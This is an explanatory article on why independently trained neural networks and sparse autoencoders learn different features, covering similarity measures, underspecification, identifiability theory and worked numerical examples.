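# Why independently trained neural networks learn different features

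## What it means for two networks to learn different features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Training usually starts from random weights and runs through the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The two networks often perform equally well, but they may detect different properties of their inputs when producing their answers. Since at least 2015, researchers have tried to measure how much those properties differ and to find out why.

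A claim that two networks learned different features should specify the level at which they are compared and the measure used. Two networks can have no weights in common and still compute exactly the same function. They can also agree on almost every output while relying on different internal quantities.

### Activations, neurons and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers $x$, forms weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every result:

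$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Each entry of $h$ is the output of one neuron, and together the entries are the layer's activations for that input. A layer of 500 neurons turns each photograph into 500 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space called the activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. If the unit vector $e$ marks the direction for "contains a dog", the dot product $e \cdot h$ gives the strength of that feature for an input with activation vector $h$. In the simplest case, $e$ points along one axis, and a single neuron carries the feature. Often $e$ points between the axes, so many neurons carry the feature together, and each of them also helps carry other features. This makes the features hard to identify by inspecting neurons one at a time.

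The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, usually much longer than $h$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

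$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and each latent has its own column of $W_{dec}$, which is its direction in activation space. The rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ is a sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{reg}(z)$$

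where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of latents. Some versions drop the penalty, keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and set the rest to zero. In the main set-up of Gerasimov and colleagues, on the early language model GPT-2, the dictionary holds 16,384 latents, of which at most 64 are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

Without sparsity, infinitely many dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, and there would be no reason to call one direction a feature rather than another. Even with sparsity, a latent is only a candidate feature. Training rewards reconstructing the activations with few active latents, and a direction can help with that even if the original network doesn't use it.

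### Four levels at which two networks can differ

Comparing the weights of two networks reveals little about whether they learned different features, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons and outputs 3 times the first activation plus 5 times the second. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming weights and the coefficients 3 and 5, changes the weight tables but not the output for any input. A layer of $n$ neurons can be reordered in $n!$ ways, so a layer of 96 neurons has about $10^{150}$ weight settings that compute the same function. Two networks' weights may therefore be far apart only because their neurons are in a different order.

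Networks can also differ in their individual features, and some of these differences carry no meaning either. Let the matrix $X$ hold a layer's activations, one row per input, and let the next layer compute $\sigma(XW + \beta)$. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the output unchanged. If $A$ were a rotation, for example, every neuron would respond to a different mixture of properties, but the next layer would receive the same information and its weights would undo the rotation.

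Activations can be rotated freely where the network passes them along linearly. Where each neuron applies a nonlinear function, the earlier layer usually cannot produce the rotated activations. The common function ReLU, for instance, turns negative values into zero, so it cannot output the negative values that a rotation readily produces. Reordering the neurons is still an exact symmetry in this case, but rotation in general is not, so the neuron axes can have a special status.

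A third level is the subspace, the set of all directions that can be made by combining a given group of directions. North and east span the same plane as north-east and south-east, although the two pairs have no direction in common. Similarly, two networks can represent human faces, for example, in the same subspace but divide it into different features.

The last level is input-output behaviour. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks behave the same way. If two classifiers are each right on 60 per cent of a set of images, the images they both get right may make up as little as 20 per cent of the set. Networks with the same representation can also behave differently. If the final layer of one network adds two features and the final layer of the other subtracts them, their outputs differ even when all their hidden activations agree. Identical weights guarantee agreement at every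 other level, and identical feature directions guarantee an identical subspace, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

### Matching features one by one

The most direct comparison looks for the counterpart of each feature. When both sets of directions lie in the same space, the natural score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(e_i, e_j') = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j'}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j' \rVert}$$

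The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Gerasimov and colleagues count a match when the cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to happen by chance.

Cosines make sense for two sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of one network. They make little sense between two networks trained separately, because the fifth neuron of one has nothing to do with the fifth neuron of the other. There one can run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations. For unit $i$ of the first network, with activation $a_i$, and unit $j$ of the second, with activation $b_j$,

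$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now each unit's mean and standard deviation over the inputs.

Once these scores are computed, the features still have to be paired. Best-match pairing matches each feature in one network to the most similar feature in the other, and several features can share the same match. One-to-one matching forbids sharing and chooses the pairing with the largest total similarity. The results differ if, for example, one network has six units for faces and the other has five. Best-match pairing gives all six a similar partner, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them with an almost unrelated partner. For sparse autoencoders the choice seems to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and found nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

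In *Convergent Learning*, the source of the faces illustration, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) posed an early form of the question by asking whether networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers of the same design on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with nearly equal accuracies of 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. They correlated every unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, 17 per cent of the units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers and 75 per cent in the fifth.

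When a unit in one network has no counterpart in the other, the other network may lack the property or may spread it over several units. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that favored using few of them. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units in both networks span the same subspaces but use different directions within them. The evidence is good for the first two layers. In the third to fifth layers, where most of the unmatched units were, the map predicted poorly even without the penalty, and they could not tell whether the features were unique to one network or the fitting had failed. Later work on sparse autoencoders found a similar pattern, in which many latents do not recur across random seeds although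 the subspace containing them does.

### An example with three directions

A case small enough to check by hand shows how a subspace can agree while every feature differs. Let three quantities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary from input to input, uncorrelated and with equal spread. Network A gives each quantity an axis of its own: $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Network B, at a point where no nonlinear function interferes, uses the directions

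$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

Each of these has length 1, because $(4+4+1)/9 = 1$. Any two of them are perpendicular; for the first pair, the dot product is $(4-2-2)/9 = 0$. The cosine between one of B's directions and one of A's axes is the corresponding coordinate, so the highest cosine for any feature is 2/3, or about 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, the two networks therefore have no matching features. Correlating activations instead gives the same numbers if the underlying quantities are uncorrelated and have equal spread.

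Yet both sets of directions span the whole three-dimensional space, and the distance between any two inputs' activations is the same in both networks. For example, the input $x = (3,0,0)$ gives the activations $(3,0,0)$ in A and $(2,2,-1)$ in B, and $x = (0,3,0)$ gives $(0,3,0)$ in A and $(2,-1,2)$ in B. The distance between the two is $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.24, in both networks. Distances match for every pair because B's directions, apart from their order, are A's axes rotated by 60 degrees about the diagonal $(1,1,1)$. If the next layer of B undoes the rotation, the outputs are identical too.

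Whether A and B "learned the same thing" depends on the purpose of the question. They differ in what their units represent, since each of A's three units represents a single quantity and each of B's three represents a mixture, but they make the same information available to later layers. The answer also depends on the threshold for a match. With a threshold of 0.65 instead of 0.7, every feature of B matches two features of A.

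### Comparing the distances between inputs

The agreement in the example is invisible to matching, and one way to pick it up is to compare the two networks' pictures of which inputs resemble which. Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Run $n$ inputs through both networks, collect the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract from each neuron its mean. The product $XX^T$ is then an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the first network, and $YY^T$ is the same table for the second. In its linear form, CKA is

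$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^T Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the simplest reading of the formula: it is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, when one treats each table as a single long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1. For networks A and B above it is exactly 1, since a rotation leaves all dot products as they were.

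An older family of scores, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), goes further and reaches its maximum whenever some invertible linear map carries one representation onto the other, that is, whenever the two span the same subspace. The rationale is that the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues had two objections. First, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can move the points almost anywhere, so every score of this kind returns the same value for practically any pair of networks. Second, training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most.

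"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested several similarity scores, including CKA and CCA, on ten image networks of the same design trained from different initial weights. For each layer, the test used each score to find the most similar layer in another network. A good score should match layers in the same position, assuming that those layers correspond, which is reasonable for networks of the same design. CKA matched them 99.3 per cent of the time and CCA at best 10.6 per cent. All the scores did fairly well on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, so the gap is partly due to the type of network tested.

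A low CKA is poor evidence, on its own, that two networks represent different properties, because CKA is sensitive to the scale of individual features. Suppose a third network uses exactly A's three axes but makes the first feature ten times as strong. Each feature still matches its counterpart in A with a cosine and a correlation of 1, but CKA drops to $102/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{10002})$, about 0.59. A hundred identical copies of the first feature at its original strength would have the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all keep the raw score low for networks that agree in the essentials.

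Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap sets aside even more. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and take the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks, regardless of their order, and 0 means that no input has any neighbours in common. The score is hard to interpret without $k$ and $n$. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated networks score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score rises to 1 for any two networks once $k$ is large enough to include all the other inputs.

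Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so large rearrangements can leave it unchanged. For example, two networks might each place tight clusters of cat, dog and aeroplane photographs along a line, with the cats at 0 and the aeroplanes at 10. One network puts the dogs at 1 and the other puts them at 9. If each cluster keeps its internal arrangement and holds more than $k+1$ photographs, the neighbour overlap is 1, while CKA is about 0.42 if the clusters are equally large.

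In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that networks grow more alike as they improve. They chose to measure similarity by neighbour overlap after their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason to prefer a lenient measure, but agreement on a lenient measure supports a weaker conclusion than agreement on a strict one would.

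The table gives the changes to one network that leave each score as it was.

| Score | Reordering the features | Rotation | Scaling all features alike | Scaling features unequally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by cosine | unchanged | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Matching by correlation | unchanged | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
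| CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Neighbour overlap | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | usually changes |

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For example, agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on neighbours, because the distances determine who the neighbours are. Two networks can agree on neighbours but not on distances, as with the photographs of dogs. The paper traces several conflicting published claims about the same models, including those about whether larger networks converge, to tests of different strength.

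### Candidate causes

Two networks' features could differ for several reasons, even after accounting for reorderings and harmless rotations. Many different solutions may fit the training data equally well, a condition called underspecification. The random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can then affect which solution a network learns because it sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The architecture, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the content of the data may also make some solutions more likely than others. For language models, the tokenizer determines the inputs by cutting text into tokens. A feature that is useful on only a few examples receives little training signal, so one network may learn it while another does not. Larger networks could learn more similar features, because they have room for more of the useful ones, or less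 similar features, because they have more ways to arrange them. Some of the difference may also come from the sparse autoencoder or other tool that reads the features out, rather than from the networks themselves.

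## Why training data leave features undetermined

A training set specifies what a network should output on a finite list of inputs. Many functions give nearly the right outputs on those inputs and similar ones, so the data do not determine which function a network learns, let alone which features it uses to compute it.

### Underspecification

The usual definition of underspecification comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which first appeared in 2020. It applies to a pipeline, the full procedure that trains a predictor and then checks it on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that played no part in training. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong held-out performance. In symbols, let $P$ be the distribution that supplies both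 the training and the held-out examples, and let

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

be the average loss of a predictor $f$. Underspecification means that the pipeline can return many different functions $f$ whose $R_P(f)$ lies within a small tolerance of the best value.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person at first infects $\beta$ others per day, and a fraction $\gamma$ of the infected recover each day. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows like $e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$. Case counts from the early weeks therefore determine $\beta-\gamma$, but not $\beta$ or $\gamma$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\beta=0.3$, $\gamma=0.1$ fit the same early curve, but about 9 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30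 per cent with the second. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

All the predictors that an underspecified pipeline returns do well on held-out data. This distinguishes underspecification from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones. Underspecification also differs from a shift between the training data and the data on which people later use the network. The predictors differ before any shift occurs, and the shift reveals the difference by introducing inputs on which they disagree.

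A distribution shift can also cause failures without underspecification. If grass predicts the label "cow" better than the animal's shape does, every well-trained network may rely on grass and therefore fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from failures that vary between equally good predictors. Reordering a layer's neurons is not underspecification either, because it does not change $f$.

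### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training a network repeatedly, changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the runs scored alike on held-out data, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs that depart from the training data in a chosen way. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, along with 30 copies of a larger model called BiT. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. Runs that performed almost identically on ordinary photographs differed much more on some of the stress tests.

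The best-known demonstration on language is McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on general text, and trained it further 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

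On held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts such as answering "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, which swap subject and object, guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, but the runs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

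Some variation between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the base-sized BERT on another sentence-pair task, MRPC. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. This noise cannot explain the variation on HANS. If errors on different sentences were independent, a test of only 300 sentences would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points at a mean accuracy of 19 per cent, far below the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues observed.

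Later analyses of the same 100 networks linked their behaviour to the solutions that training had found. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful group used features of sentence structure, while the other nearly ignored word order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that the loss on MNLI rises along the straight line between the weights of two networks from different groups. It also found curved paths between the groups along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant while the loss on the HANS word-overlap pairs rises to a peak. Every point on such a path is a network that fits MNLI about equally well, so the data allow a range of solutions, including some unlike those in either group.

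The pattern has persisted in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs, each with a different random seed, that adapted a language model to transcribe speech. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of the training data, the six runs differed by 0.04 points in word error rate, the standard measure of transcription errors. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run that scored best on LibriSpeech scored worst. All six started from the same weights, so the seeds changed only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

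### Equal outputs, different features

Even if the data determined the function completely, so that two networks gave the same output probabilities on every possible input, their features could still differ. Let $h(x)$ be the $M$ activations of the last hidden layer, and let the output layer compute one score for each possible output, $s(x) = Wh(x)$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the activations $Ah(x)$ with the output weights $WA^{-1}$ give the same scores. This is the same freedom that Kornblith and colleagues described between hidden layers. If the earlier layers can produce $Ah(x)$, then $h$ and $Ah$ fit any data equally well.

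Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under certain conditions this is the only freedom left. Their theorem covers networks that turn scores into probabilities in the usual way,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h(x))}$$

where $w_y$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to output $y$. Let a second network, with $h'$ and $w'$, assign the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of one output $a$ by that of another output $b$ cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

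$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h(x) = (w'_a - w'_b)\cdot h'(x)$$

for every input $x$. Now choose $M$ pairs of outputs and put the $M$ difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first network and $L'$ for the second. The $M$ equations become $L^T h(x) = L'^T h'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$h'(x) = (L'^T)^{-1}L^T h(x) = Ah(x)$$

with a single matrix $A$ for all inputs.

The diversity condition requires $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which is possible only with at least $M+1$ possible outputs. Language models usually meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible output tokens, and its activation vectors have far fewer entries. ResNet-50 does not meet it on ImageNet, because its last hidden layer has 2,048 units and there are only 1,000 classes. The theorem also requires the two networks to assign equal probabilities on all inputs, which would take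 unlimited data and perfect training, and it applies only to the last hidden layer.

Identifiability up to a linear map ensures that if a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can read a property from one network, another linear probe can read it from the other, because $u \cdot h'(x) = (A^T u)\cdot h(x)$. But the map may rotate and stretch the space, so individual directions need not match. The two three-dimensional networks in the earlier example would satisfy the theorem, even though they had no matching features at a threshold of 0.7. Recovering individual directions requires a further assumption about the activations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions, can remove a remaining rotation, so that the representations nearly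 agree except for the order and signs of their coordinates.

Roeder and colleagues used a version of CCA to compare the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were, as the theorem would suggest. But the theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because their activation vectors have different lengths. A high correlation is also weaker than the exact linear relation the theorem predicts. The result concerns only how similar two networks are to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from whether either network recovers the true factors behind the data.

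### Nearly equal outputs

Trained networks never agree exactly, so the practical value of the theorem depends on whether nearly equal probabilities give nearly equivalent representations. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over inputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this average can be as small as one likes while no linear map relates the two representations.

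Two networks can have a small KL divergence between their outputs and still differ greatly in the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs, which the proof of Roeder and colleagues uses. Suppose one network, shown a photograph of a cat, assigns probability 0.9999 to "cat", 0.00009 to "dog" and 0.00001 to "aeroplane", and a second network swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence is about 0.0002, because it weights each output by its probability. But the logarithm of the ratio of "dog" to "aeroplane" is 2.2 in the first network and −2.2 in the second. Making the "dog" and "aeroplane" probabilities ten times smaller would shrink the divergence further and leave these logarithms unchanged.

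Nielsen and colleagues generalize this by constructing two networks. Both cluster inputs by class, but the second arranges the clusters in a different order and moves its output weights to match. Lengthening the output weights makes both networks more confident without changing their hidden activations. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence between their outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

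Similar rearrangements have been observed in real training, though in an artificial setting. Two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had to represent every image with only two numbers before the output layer. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their CCA score was 0.55. This is good evidence that networks with nearly equal test losses can have different representations. However, the two networks did not predict nearly equal probabilities, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The order of the clusters also matters more in two dimensions than it would in a layer with hundreds.

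Similar outputs do imply similar representations when output similarity is measured more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much differences in log-probability vary, so that unlikely outputs count as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their dissimilarity score for the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, and even their CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound from the difference between the networks' logits. That bound is weak when the output layer makes little use of some directions in the representation, because large differences along them barely affect the logits.

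Language models trained from different seeds may not even assign nearly equal probabilities to the next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the KL divergence between such models during training. The models first became more alike, then diverged, and only the larger ones later converged again. The models also agreed less reliably on rare tokens than on frequent ones.

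### When several features each suffice

These theorems show how much the features can vary without changing the outputs, but they do not explain why one network would learn a useful feature that another lacks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trace this difference to redundancy in the data. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and most photographs of cars show all three. Allen-Zhu and Li call such data multi-view.

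In the simplest illustration, each of two classes has two features. Both features of the correct class appear in 80 per cent of the examples, only one in a further 10 per cent, and only the other in the last 10 per cent. During training, a network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90 per cent of the examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to further learning. The remaining examples are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises those examples by their noise. It ends with 100 per cent accuracy on the training data and 90 per cent on new data. Which feature it learns for each class depends on the initial weights, and the two are equally likely.

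A model with two weights shows both the redundancy and the loss of the training signal. Let $x_1$ stand for headlights and $x_2$ for wheels. Each is $+1$ in photographs of cars, $-1$ in other photographs, and 0 if the relevant part of the picture is hidden. The network computes the score $s = ax_1 + bx_2$ and gives "car" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If nothing is hidden, the loss depends only on the sum $a+b$, so the weights $(6,0)$, $(0,6)$ and $(3,3)$ all fit equally well. The strength of the training signal from an example is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. This probability falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.0025 once $a+b$ reaches 6.

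The initial weights matter if each signal passes through two layers. Suppose for simplicity that the two weights on each route are equal, so that $a = u^2$ and $b = v^2$, and that training adjusts $u$ and $v$. With learning rate $\eta$ and training signal $r$, one step of gradient descent changes them to

$$u(1+2\eta r), \qquad v(1+2\eta r)$$

Both $u$ and $v$ grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If $u$ starts at 0.03 and $v$ at 0.01, then $a$ remains nine times as large as $b$, and the network reaches a total of 6 with $a=5.4$ and $b=0.6$. A second network that starts with the two values swapped ends with $a=0.6$ and $b=5.4$. Both networks give "car" a probability of 0.9975 when headlights and wheels are visible. When only the headlights are visible, the first gives 0.996 and the second 0.65. In this tiny model, training examples with hidden headlights would eventually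 strengthen the first network's weaker weight. A large network can memorise those examples instead, as Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

Their evidence from real networks comes mostly from ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.66 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points between seeds. An ensemble of ten reached 76.85 per cent. Training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave 68.88 per cent, so the extra size alone does not explain the gain. A single new network trained to imitate the ensemble's output probabilities reached 73.74 per cent. One network can therefore learn at least some of what the ensemble added, even though it did not do so through ordinary training on the labels.

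In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested directly for redundancy by using the channels in an intermediate layer of a trained network as the input for new networks. A channel is a group of units that all respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The new networks reached 81.23 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all 160 channels and 80.12 per cent with an eighth of them. Many of the channels must therefore carry information that others also carry, as the theory requires. The proof itself covers only two-layer networks on artificial data with separate, equally useful features. The ensemble results fit the theory, but they show only that the networks make different errors. Identifying the features behind those errors requires examining the networks' internal activity.

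### When training always finds the same solution

Separate runs find different good solutions only if many exist and the training procedure does not lead to the same one each time. In the two-weight model, suppose training adjusts $a$ and $b$ directly, starting from the same values as before, 0.0009 and 0.0001. Each step now adds the same amount to both, so the network ends at 3.0004 and 2.9996. Swapping the initial values makes almost no difference. The data and the set of equally good solutions are the same as in the two-layer version, but every run that starts near zero ends near $(3,3)$.

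This is a case of a general result about linear models with squared or similar losses. Gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so among the weights that produce a given set of scores, it finds those with the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a convex problem with such a penalty has a single lowest point, so neither the seed nor the choice of optimiser affects where successful training ends. Deep networks lack this guarantee, and the scatter on HANS and Common Voice shows that their training does reach different solutions.

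Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the data determined the result. Given HANS sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers", McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks nearly always inferred that the senators helped the managers, and no run scored above 4 per cent on such pairs. The runs had the same training examples, but they also shared an architecture, an optimiser and initial BERT weights, and any of these could have produced the mistake.

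## Differences introduced by the tool that extracts the features

Researchers who compare the features of two language models often train a sparse autoencoder on each and look for matching latents. If a latent in one autoencoder has no match in the other, the networks may represent different properties, or the autoencoders may have divided similar activations in different ways. Training two autoencoders on the same network separates these explanations, because any disagreement must then come from the autoencoders.

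### Two dictionaries from one network

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several language models. Their main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model whose training text is public. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the outputs of its sixth feedforward layer, the part of a Transformer layer that processes each token separately. Every autoencoder received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initial weights differed.

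Each latent has an encoder vector that determines when it activates, as well as a direction in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose computed one pairing from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings joined the same two latents and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

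On Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the latents passed this test. On Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 latents passed. An earlier post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, gave 53 per cent for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment, so the exact share is less certain than the general result. If Llama and an exact copy of it each had their own autoencoder, the copy would seem by this test to lack 70 per cent of the original's features.

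With nine autoencoders instead of two, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other runs, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched. Some latents must therefore recur in most runs and others in almost none.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the text that activates each latent, then tested whether the description could predict activation on other text. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description gave correct predictions 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words.

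### How often each latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the chance of a match for each latent separately. They trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, meaning the running total to which each layer adds its output. All 96 received the same billion tokens in the same order. For latent $i$ of one autoencoder, with direction $e_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 that contain a direction close to it:

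$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ has a match and 0 otherwise. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, which requires at least 91 matches, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means at most four. The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. In their comparison of autoencoder types, 52.2 per cent of the latents in this set-up were stable and 9.8 per cent were unstable. Agreement was much better than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionary was half the size of the one for Pythia and the test did not compare encoder vectors.

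Stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. According to automatic descriptions, unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable latents more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" occurred in 4.1 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0 per cent of those of stable latents.

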